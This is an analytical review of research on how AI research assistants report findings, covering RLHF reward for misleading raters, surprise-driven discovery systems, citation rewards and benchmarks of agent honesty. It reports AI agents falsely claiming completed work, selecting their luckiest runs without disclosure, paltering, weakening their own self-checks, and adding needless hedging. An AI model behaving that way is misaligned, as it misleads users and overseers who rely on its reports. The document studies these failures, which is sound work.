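The detection condition implies that training may reward a model for making its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happens under ordinary preference training in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They used two reward models for the stories, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they used a simple automatic test in place of a human rater.

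The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers about stories within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes each. The evaluators approved more of the outputs the model produced after training, although these were barely more accurate, if at all. They also approved more of the wrong outputs, as the table shows.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
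|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read. Evaluators withheld approval from 53–70% of wrong outputs before training and 30–52% afterwards. These detection rates are all above the 20% threshold, so with a bonus of 0.405 and a penalty of 2, overclaiming would not increase the expected reward. But the evaluators' only task was to decide whether an output was correct, and raters who only have to choose the better of two reports may check less carefully for errors.

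In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them in training. The model usually could not have known the right answer, and in the critics' reruns it gave almost the same letter every time. The reward models did not see the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

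The critics repeated the story experiment with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they kept the new setup but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Cutting the stories had a large effect, but the newer model or the added reasoning may explain part of the difference from the original result.

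The corrected experiment covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators, so it does not show that the effect is absent elsewhere. Wen replied that developers often shorten texts and that withholding the story imitated judges who have no time to read it. But the paper had presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning that texts were shortened or the story withheld. Given the critique, the paper is weak evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people.

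A rater who sees a finished report but not the discarded analyses is in much the same position as the reward model in the faulty setup, which was not given the story. But a research assistant, unlike the story model, usually has the data it needs to give an honest answer. The corrected result suggests that a capable model with good information may earn reward more easily by being accurate than by being persuasive, at least when the reward model can check the answer against the source.

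Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes this incentive for models trained on feedback from users, some of whom are easier to manipulate than others. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which preference training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On one benchmark, the training also greatly increased unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Reporting only the most striking of several accurate analyses would be paltering.

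The general argument therefore holds without Wen's experiment, but it depends on a bonus that nobody has measured. The bonus may not be positive, since Mahoney's reviewers marked down the results that should have surprised them. The formula amplifies a dislike as strongly as a preference. If only 40% of raters chose the striking draft, training with β at 0.1 would cut its share from 10% to about 0.2%. Raters who disliked surprising findings in general could teach an assistant to leave out even those with good evidence, and a developer who penalised surprise without first measuring the raters' preference could make these omissions worse.

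## Systems steered towards surprise or impact

Some developers deliberately reward surprise or influence. Their systems show how a strong, explicit reward of this kind affects research output, but not whether ordinary raters favour surprising findings.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Programmers rewarded machines for surprise long before AI systems wrote research reports. To make an agent explore a maze, a programmer can have it predict what it will see next and give it more reward the larger its prediction error. This works well while the errors come from things the agent has yet to learn. But if the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the screen, so it gets the most reward by staying in front of it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

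An agent that knows a coin is fair gives each side a probability of one half, so a reward of −log₂ *p* gives it 1 bit for every flip, no matter how many flips it has seen. A reward for Bayesian surprise, the change in an observer's beliefs, shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. If the agent starts with no idea how biased the coin is, the first flip is worth 0.28 bits. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the next flip is worth about 0.007 bits, because it hardly changes the agent's estimate of the bias.

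This protection holds only if the agent carries its beliefs forward from one observation to the next and updates them correctly, so that a lucky streak does not convince it that a fair coin is biased. A system that searches a dataset for surprising findings can fail both conditions.

### How AutoDiscovery searches

*AutoDiscovery* applies Bayesian surprise to data analysis. The user supplies a dataset and a description of it but no research question, and the system decides what to test. The reward steers the search and does not retrain the language model. For each hypothesis, the system works through five steps:

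1. The language model proposes an experiment and a hypothesis about how it will turn out.
2. The program shows the model the hypothesis alone and asks 30 times whether it is true. The model's answers vary because of random sampling.
3. The model writes and runs code for the experiment. Other copies of the model interpret the output and check that the code followed the plan.
4. The program asks the same question 30 more times, this time with the results included.
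5. The program turns the answers into a belief before the experiment and a belief after it.

If the model answers "true" *k* times before the results and *m* times after them, the two beliefs are

$$\text{before} = \frac{1 + k}{32} \qquad\qquad \text{after} = \frac{1 + k + m}{62}$$

The second formula pools all 60 answers, so the first impression still counts for half. The program records a surprise when the belief reaches or crosses 50% in either direction.

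| "True" before (of 30) | "True" after (of 30) | Belief before | Belief after | Surprise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 16% | 53% | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 16% | 40% | No |
| 20 | 30 | 66% | 82% | No |
| 27 | 2 | 88% | 48% | Yes |

The developers pool the answers because the model does not take its earlier estimate into account when given new evidence. In one test, the model gave the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan a 96% chance. They then showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, and the estimate fell to 51%, as if there had been no earlier one. Pooling raised it to 74%.

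Pooling is still a crude substitute for Bayes' theorem. The belief before the experiment cannot fall below 1 in 32, or about 3%, so the program treats an absurd hypothesis much like an unlikely one. If all 30 answers after the experiment are "true", the final belief is at least 50%, however improbable the hypothesis was. A model that answers "true" whenever the p-value is significant could therefore produce a surprise from any doubtful hypothesis that passes one test.

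The system then has to choose where to look next. It arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis grows out of an earlier one and the model sees the results along that branch. A standard formula scores each branch:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here *N* is the number of visits to the branch, *N*<sub>parent</sub> is the number of visits to the point it grew from, and *C* sets the weight given to exploring. Suppose one branch has produced four surprises in ten visits and another has produced none in two. With *C* at 1, the first scores 1.10 and the second 1.58, so the system tries the second, less-visited branch. With *C* at 0, it would stay with the first, which has already produced surprises.

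The developers ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and did best on 17 of the datasets. The system used the language model GPT-4o in these runs. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the tree search did no better than a greedy search that always followed the most rewarding branch.

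### Whether people were surprised or interested

The developers also ran the search with three other rewards, each based on the model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject then rated 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. They rated 67% of the hypotheses from the belief-shift search as surprising, compared with 21% when the reward was usefulness, 15% when it was interest, and 11% when it was the model's direct answer about surprise. When raters are grouped by how well they knew the subject, the rate in each group is slightly lower than the overall 67% (62% to 66%). The overall figure therefore can't be a simple average, but the gap between the rewards is too large for this to matter.

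The 11% figure matters for AI raters because asking a model whether something is surprising was a poor way to find what surprised people. Comparing the model's answers before and after it saw the evidence worked much better.

The 67% does not show that the findings were true. People in the survey saw each hypothesis without its result and were asked how strongly they believed it. The developers presumably counted a finding as surprising when that belief disagreed with the system's conclusion. A false conclusion would surprise a well-informed person as easily as a real discovery, and perhaps more often.

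Average interest hardly varied, ranging on a scale from 0 to 1 from 0.73 for the belief-shift reward to 0.76 for the model's direct answer about surprise, with the other two in between. Usefulness ratings stayed between 0.78 and 0.80. If people simply found surprising things more interesting, the belief-shift search should have scored clearly higher for interest.

However, this is only weak evidence about findings, because people rated their interest without seeing any results. A rater who read a plausible hypothesis had no chance to be surprised if the data later contradicted it. To test whether raters prefer surprising findings, the developers would have to show them the results before asking for ratings.

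### Five hundred tests on one dataset

*AutoDiscovery* does not correct for the number of hypotheses tested. If none of the 500 hypotheses were true and each experiment used the usual 5% threshold, about 25 experiments would still produce significant results by chance. One sample output appears to adjust p-values for several comparisons within a single experiment, but that does not correct for testing 500 hypotheses.

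The instructions also encourage the model to build new variables from existing ones and to analyse subsets of the data, which multiplies the possible tests. A chance finding raises the score of its branch, which leads the search to related hypotheses. Because these are tested on the same data, they may show the same chance pattern and appear to confirm the finding.

Two members of the team checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged about 98% of them valid and correctly coded. But correct code can still produce a false positive, and the team did not test the findings on new data. The team warns that the system sometimes refers to variables that are not in the dataset, which could lead to spurious findings if nobody checks.

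False negatives may be a bigger problem than false positives. The developers found that surprises more often changed the model's belief from "true" to "false", because the model had predicted a pattern that the data did not show. Rewarding changed beliefs therefore rewards null results, which journals and ordinary raters may undervalue. But if an experiment with low power misses a real effect, the model may treat the null result as a refutation, and the program will record a surprise that is wrong.

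The noisy TV problem can also arise from a corrupted dataset. Suppose an error has shuffled the columns so that no variable is related to any other, and the model predicts that half of its 500 hypotheses will hold. If each is tested at the 5% significance level, about 238 of the 250 predicted to hold will fail, and about 12 of the other 250 will succeed by chance. Half of all the hypotheses will then count as surprises, although the only thing to learn is that the file is broken. An observer who updated their beliefs after each result would soon stop expecting hypotheses about these data to hold. AutoDiscovery would keep recording surprises because it gets its starting belief from the hypothesis alone.

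In February 2026 the developers changed the method. The model can now answer "maybe true" or decline to comment, the reward depends on the size of the belief change, and users can set how much weight the evidence carries. Lowering that weight could make the system more cautious. If the model answered "true" once before the results and 30 times after them, the original formula would give a belief of 52%, while halving the weight of the evidence would give 36%. But the setting applies equally to every result, so a finding that survived one test gets the same weight as the best of 500.

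### Scoring support and value separately

A separate team has measured how well AutoDiscovery's evidence supports its claims. In *STATEFUL DISCOVERY*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared five systems on 40 open-ended tasks, each with a real dataset and no question to answer. All five used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, and could run code up to 40 times per task. An AI judge scored every claim from 1 to 5 on both support and discovery value, which is how much the claim added to a basic first analysis of the same data.

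A more interesting claim can have less support in the data. For example, the measurements in a reading dataset show directly that dyslexic readers were slower. The claim that reading in a second language makes their difficulty worse would be more interesting, but the data cannot support it unless the two groups did comparable tasks.

The table shows the average scores and the share of claims that scored at least 4 for both support and value. The plain agent had the same tools but no special method for discovery. OpenEvolve repeatedly changes a program and keeps the changes that score well, SAGA revises its own goals as it works, and StatefulDiscovery is the team's system.

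| System | Support | Value | Claims high on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 12.3% |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 9.3% |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 4.6% |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 20.8% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 24.5% |

AutoDiscovery's claims had weaker support than the plain agent's and were only slightly more valuable. This fits the worry that rewarding surprise weakens support, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect, because the two systems also plan, check and report their work differently. AutoDiscovery also had far fewer attempts in this comparison than the 500 its developers gave it.

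The result also depended on the data. On the 13 tasks from BLADE, a collection of datasets that AutoDiscovery's developers had used themselves, the system's claims averaged 4.42 for support and 2.63 for value, compared with 4.11 and 2.33 for the plain agent's claims. The overall deficit came from the other tasks, most of which were in computational biology, so a reward for surprise does not have to reduce support on every kind of task.

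OpenEvolve failed in the opposite way. Its claims were the best supported but the least valuable, so a developer who looked only at support would have chosen it. About a fifth of the claims merely described the files or their format, and two-thirds of the rest were simple associations or summaries.

Chen and colleagues then built up their own system one part at a time, running all 40 tasks at each stage.

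| Stage | Support | Value | Claims | High on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 12.3% |
| Adds a list of patterns to follow up | 3.52 | 2.63 | 283 | 13.8% |
| Adds competing hypotheses | 3.18 | 3.23 | 277 | 22.4% |
| Adds a review of the evidence | 3.63 | 3.11 | 142 | 26.8% |
| Adds control over what to investigate next | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 24.5% |

As the agent pursued patterns and explanations, value scores rose from 2.47 to 3.23 and support scores fell from 4.22 to 3.18. Support fell because more ambitious claims are harder to support, not because of a reward for surprise. A review of the evidence then marked each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive. This recovered almost half of the lost support with little loss of value, but it also halved the number of claims. Scores varied widely between tasks, so the smaller differences between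 stages could be noise.

The agent also needs a lasting record of what remains uncertain. When the team removed the saved notes on earlier rounds but kept the other parts, value rose slightly to 3.27 while support fell to 3.11, and only 13% of claims scored high on both. The team believes that without the notes, the agent could still find interesting directions but lost track of the limits of its evidence.

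StatefulDiscovery also uses surprise, but mainly to decide what to study. Before each analysis, the agent writes down the effect it expects, then compares it with the result. If the rest of the investigation is settled, a surprising result can start a new one. Otherwise, the agent records it as a concern. The agent therefore checks an unexpected result further before basing a claim on it.

To check the AI judge, the team had two people with PhD-level training score 120 claims on each scale. The rank correlation between the judge and the average human score was 0.78 for value and 0.69 for support, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.86 and 0.81. The judge was reasonably good on both scales but worse on support, the score needed to counter a preference for striking claims.

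The judge also received only the evidence attached to each claim, so a chance result selected as the best of 40 analyses could still get full marks for support.

### Training on citations

Citations let developers reward influence without hiring raters. Tong and colleagues trained a model on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by subfield and date. The preferred paper in each pair had at least eight more citations than the other, whose count was at least 30% lower. About 83% of the pairs came from physics. The training had two stages.

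In the first stage, a language model read the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasoned about them, and predicted which had more citations. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The larger of the team's two main models improved from 70% to 83% accuracy on new pairs, compared with 82% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

In the second stage, another model read a recent, highly cited paper and proposed several follow-up ideas. The smaller trained judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Nobody had to rate the ideas or carry them out.

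Three other language models then compared ideas from before and after training, and by majority vote preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time. When the team trained the same generator with a judge that had learned nothing from citations, the generator's later ideas still won 73% of the time. So well over half of the improvement came from training against a language model's opinions, and the rest came from citations.

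A model can also learn citation levels directly. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had a language model extract the research goal and main idea, but not the results, from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five levels by citations per year, from at most 0.32 in the lowest level to at least 40 in the highest. They used half of the papers to train a reward model to predict the level from the goal and the idea, and the other half to train a generator, first to imitate published ideas and then to produce ideas with high predicted levels.

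The reward model picked the correct level out of five 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5, and came within one level 91% of the time. AI evaluators judged 52% of the final generator's ideas impactful relative to a published idea with the same goal, up from 31% for the original model. GPT-4.1 approved 82% of the ideas, while GPT-5.1 approved only 20%. Both preferred the final generator to the earlier versions, but their judgments could not establish whether an idea would work.

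### What else citations reward

Tong's team argue that citations reflect the judgment of a whole research community, built up over years, rather than one hired rater's preference. The philosopher David Hume similarly thought that the joint verdict of qualified judges could set a standard of taste in art. Citations are also plentiful and free, and a model cannot flatter a community into citing a paper that already exists, as it might flatter a rater.

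Some of the evidence supports this view. The larger judge, trained only on citations, also predicted which of two conference papers had the better review scores, with 88.5% accuracy. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when the team matched papers by author and institution, and separately by topic, so the judge had learned more than how to recognise famous names or popular topics.

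But the judge was almost as good at predicting attention. After training, it chose the paper with more online attention, as measured by the company Altmetric, 86% of the time, up from 78%. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that scientific judgment carries over to other measures. It could equally mean that the judge learned what gets noticed, since striking claims, and not only important ones, attract news coverage and social media posts. In one of the team's examples, the judge chose a paper by reasoning about its topic, its likely momentum and how long interest in it would last. That reasoning suits the task but has little to do with whether the paper is right.

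Kale and colleagues criticise this approach because a judge that reads abstracts may respond to the wording of results or to a popular topic. The topic mattered in their own data, where a simple statistical model given only the words of the research goal predicted the right citation level 34% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Adding the idea raised this to just 36%. Their training method removes part of this problem by comparing several ideas for the same goal, so none gains from the goal's popularity. An idea can still gain by using a fashionable technique.

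It is harder to tell from citations whether a finding is true. None of these tests measures whether the trained judges prefer findings that hold up, and papers that failed to replicate have, if anything, been cited more than those that succeeded. Researchers could test for this preference cheaply by giving a citation-trained judge pairs of studies in which one replicated and the other did not.

The danger is smaller for ideas than for finished reports. An idea is a proposal to find something out, so it makes sense to ask how much success would matter, and a later experiment can still prove the idea wrong. If developers used the same reward for finished reports, there might be no later experiment to correct a false claim that sounded influential.

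Even idea generators can predict results for methods that nobody has built. Kale's team told their models not to claim results or use the phrase "state-of-the-art", but the final generator wrote that its proposed method for detecting faked faces would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets" with less labelled data. The version trained only to imitate published ideas also predicted improvements, so the tendency may come from the style of papers and not from the citation reward. One example is not enough to tell whether the reward made it worse.

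Gu and colleagues, who trained idea generators on individual researchers' ratings, tested how much their quality checks mattered. They removed a separate AI judge that penalised unfaithful, unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent proposals, leaving only a learned model of one AI rater's taste, that of GPT-5.6 Terra, and limits on format and length. Terra preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons, so optimising for a model of its taste without the judge had produced ideas that Terra itself liked less. Removing the neutral rewriting mattered less. Terra preferred the full version in 45 of 76 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance.

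## How research assistants report their results today

Current research assistants overstate some findings and obscure others with needless caveats. They also make false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run ten trials when they ran nine. Such a claim can hide a serious gap, but nobody would find the claim itself surprising, so it is weak evidence about a preference for surprising findings.

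### Inflated findings

In Trehan and Chopra's four attempts to produce machine-learning papers automatically, the writing agent described its work as "the first ever paper" on a subject or credited it with "seminal contributions", whatever the results were. They call this a "eureka instinct". Part of the problem began before the writing, because the agent that evaluated the experiments relied on summary files from the agent that had run them and did not examine the raw logs. Any optimism in the summaries therefore carried over into the paper.

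Trehan and Chopra suspect that preference training is the cause, because it rewards models for being agreeable and helpful, which favours optimistic readings of the evidence. They did not test this. They ran each of the four ideas once and had no version of the model from before preference training for comparison. The agreeableness they suspect would also inflate expected findings as readily as surprising ones.

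The one paper they finished reported that a plausible method for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, does not work well. It was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 submissions to a conference for AI-written papers. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer credited it with exposing the method's limits, although the human thought it would have mattered more if it had also explored alternatives. Overexcited agents can evidently still produce a publishable negative result, at least when people tone down the draft.

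For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models fell short, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved. According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents carried out many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch removed the selection that broke the task's rules.

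This is the winner's curse in an agent's own report. It can occur without a preference for surprising findings, because an agent rewarded for high scores has the same reason to pick its luckiest run.

Assistants can also inflate a finding by leaving out its limits. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models, which are now old, with the original texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. A summary that changes "the drug helped these patients" to "the drug helps patients" claims much more without misstating any number.

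### When the paper and the work disagree

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Scientists, nearly all with ties to American national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and they had no time limit. None of the 135 papers they wrote met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check.

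An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. A paper failed if it broke even one integrity rule, and many broke several.

| Fault | Papers affected, of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Test data used during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
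| Misreported results for the method being compared | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

The faults closest to inflated findings, misleading comparisons and conclusions, affected only 21 papers. None of the 45 papers by the three best agents (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) had these faults, although 24 failed the check for other reasons. The figure of 114 is therefore mostly evidence of inaccurate reporting, not a rate of exaggeration.

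Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. In 47 of these, the number was in the files but described something else. One agent gave a standard deviation as if it were an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as its own method's. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of quantum operations by 1.57, a figure that appeared in its files only as a running time of 1.57 seconds. The other six numbers had no source in the files, though some may have been results that the agents calculated but never saved.

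The labelled sample deliberately included many well-supported claims. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh's team estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers come from the wrong source. An automatic check that only looks for the number somewhere in the agent's files would accept nearly all of these mistakes.

This suggests that outright invention of numbers is uncommon, but 68 papers still contained false claims of completed work, mostly about what the agent did. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Lee's team read the full records of 64 attempts and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58 of them. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned eight experiments of one kind but left four out of its schedule. It then based its completeness check on that schedule, so the check reported that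 all 41 runs had finished.

The verdicts also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh's team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge passed 6. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents as the most accurate and the open-weight models as the least, so this ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate.

### Claiming work that never happened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, isolated false claims about work by choosing a task where a program could check them. In their test, OverclaimBench, an agent is asked to review a set of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and to explain how it did the review. All the files fit within the model's memory. A program then checks which files the agent opened, and counts a file as read if the agent saw even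 one line that appears nowhere else.

Across 1,140 runs of 12 models, agents left at least one file unread 68% of the time. They explicitly claimed that 53% of these incomplete reviews were complete, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%. Smyth's team call the first two groups misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

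The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate part of the work to other agents. The reviews that were still incomplete were no more honest, and among the Claude models a larger share of them were misleading. When models left files unread, the more capable ones were no more honest than weaker ones from the same family.

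These rates come from five demanding scenarios, which the team designed partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore do not apply to agents' work in general, but ordinary coding work shows a similar pattern. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success made up 69% of the false claims. One agent reported "Done" after its code passed 225 tests, but it had sent the code to the wrong place and had not finished the user's request.

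### Agents that dropped their best claims

The clearest counterexample to the suspected bias comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The people who had written the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

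For one question, the agent studied how far developers can control the personas that language models adopt. It planned to report that training a model on one trait would also change untrained behaviour, but abandoned the claim when an early test found no such effect. Its new headline claim also failed when it later compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the agent reported both setbacks.

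The other question was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agent's attempts failed, and it settled on a negative result. When a later test seemed to reverse that result, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. An agent that preferred striking results could easily have justified not checking further.

Kirgis's team read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling. Before the results were known, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agent would search for significant results or pick favourable ones. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative finding.

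The papers were honest, but the original authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. The second agent also concluded from a few failed detectors that no detector of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". This overclaimed from a null result, since the evidence supported only the claim that none of the six signals the agent tried had helped.

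The set-up may also have encouraged the agents to make modest claims. They had to get repeated reviews from AI systems, and the built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but seldom designed better experiments. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to gaming the task, since the agent had to submit a paper of some kind. The experiment shows that agents can give up attractive claims when the data go against them, but it covered only two research questions, too few to show how often they do so.

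### Defensive writing

Models also tended to add caveats in a larger experiment. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. Each model saw only the paragraph and a note on where it came from. Another model then counted the qualifications that the original paragraph did not support, such as a warning that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion.

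The table gives the number of unsupported qualifications per 100 words in two kinds of paragraph, and the share of the authors' claims that each model weakened or retracted.

| Writer | Analysis of results | Discussion | Claims weakened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
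| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.55 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

The newer GPT models are therefore much more cautious than the human authors were. The wording of the request matters a great deal. When Liao's team asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported qualifications. Most of these qualifications returned when the team asked for scientific accuracy, and the models added the most when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Asking them to maximise the chance of acceptance had a much smaller effect, so the models seem to respond more to expected criticism than to possible acceptance.

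Some of this caution was justified. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes to 48 claims against the full papers, and both judged 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. When both students called a change a retraction, they never both considered the original claim well supported. In these cases the model was correcting overclaiming by people. The qualifications it added were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, and both considered 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

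Two AI reviewers scored GPT-6 Astra's cautious paragraphs 1.2 points higher out of 10 than its polished ones. The team then had Grok 4.7 delete the qualifications and change nothing else, to test whether they had raised the scores. Overall scores fell by 0.8 points and soundness scores by 1.1. Part of the drop may be due to content that was lost with the qualifications, since scores fell more when the cuts were longer.

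Four doctoral students who read both kinds of paragraph, without knowing how they differed, had the opposite reaction. They rated the defensive paragraphs harder to read, averaging 5.1 out of 7 for ease compared with 5.8 for the others, and thought their authors sounded less certain. They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra caveats did not cause misunderstanding. The sample was small, and the students did not say which version they would choose as raters.

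A developer who used such AI reviewers as raters could train a model to hedge more, which is the opposite of the suspected bias. Both can occur in one report if an assistant states a striking claim in the title and surrounds it with routine warnings in the text. It is unclear how the preference for caveats would carry over to a full report. The reviewers in this experiment saw single paragraphs and were told to assume that the numbers were correct, whereas Li's team, whose AI reviewer read whole papers, had found signs that negative wording lowered scores.

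### Four possible causes

Raters' preference for surprising findings is only one possible cause of misleading reports. Assistants may also write them because they imitate published papers, because training rewarded them for finishing tasks, or because they make mistakes. Each cause should leave somewhat different evidence.

| Possible cause | What should go wrong | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
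| Raters favour surprise | Surprising findings sound stronger than expected ones with equal support | It appears or grows during preference training |
| Models imitate published papers | Reports claim novelty and leave out failed attempts, much as papers do | It is present before preference training |
| Training rewards finishing | Agents call unfinished work complete, however dull the claim | It grows on long or tedious tasks and shrinks if training rewards admissions |
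| Agents make plain errors | Mistakes flatter the result about as often as they harm it | It shrinks with better records and more able models |

Error clearly explains part of the problem. A preference for surprising findings would not lead an agent to report a running time as a count of quantum operations. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an analysis of 619 scientific reasoning tasks, in which AI agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks. They changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. An agent that fails to update will exaggerate if it first guessed an exciting result and will be too cautious if it first guessed that nothing would happen.

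If unsupported numbers made the agent's own method look better far more often than worse, that would be evidence against simple carelessness, but not proof, because careless mistakes can also lean one way. An agent that plans 400 rounds of training, stops at 320 and writes its paper from the plan will overstate its work without any incentive to do so. Agents fall short of a plan more often than they exceed it, so mistakes of this kind will usually be in the agent's favor.

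OverclaimBench cannot show whether agents overclaim more often than they underclaim either. It checks for false claims of completeness only among incomplete reviews, and does not count agents that read everything but reported a gap. Still, plain error is a poor explanation for defensive writing, since the same models stopped adding unsupported caveats when the request changed.

Rewards for finishing are the best fit for false claims of completed work. A model can say in one sentence that it has completed a review that may take hours, and a rater who sees only the final report will rarely catch a false claim, so training can reward overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce the habit. In one, the grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing report of it, so it rewards both. In the other, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it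 reports, so training never teaches it whether the work or the report matters. Letting the grader read the agent's full record would help in the first case. The second would also require training tasks that give the model a reason to stop early.

OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, were misleading in 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Either this training does not generalize well to tasks that are possible but tedious, or other parts of training still discourage admitting failure. Smyth's team did not train any models, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

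Imitation is a plausible explanation because language models learn from a literature with few null results. Trehan and Chopra point out that records of failed attempts are largely missing from it, and they quote two mathematicians who observe that papers seldom explain why an obvious approach does not work. A model trained on such papers might write as if success were the normal outcome. In Kale's experiment, the idea generator trained only to imitate published work already predicted improvements from methods that nobody had built.

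Imitation alone, however, should make AI reports about as bold or as cautious as human ones. The summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied generalised more than human summaries did, and GPT-6 Astra hedged far more than human authors. The agents in Kirgis's experiment also wrote negative-results papers, which are rare in the literature they had learned from.

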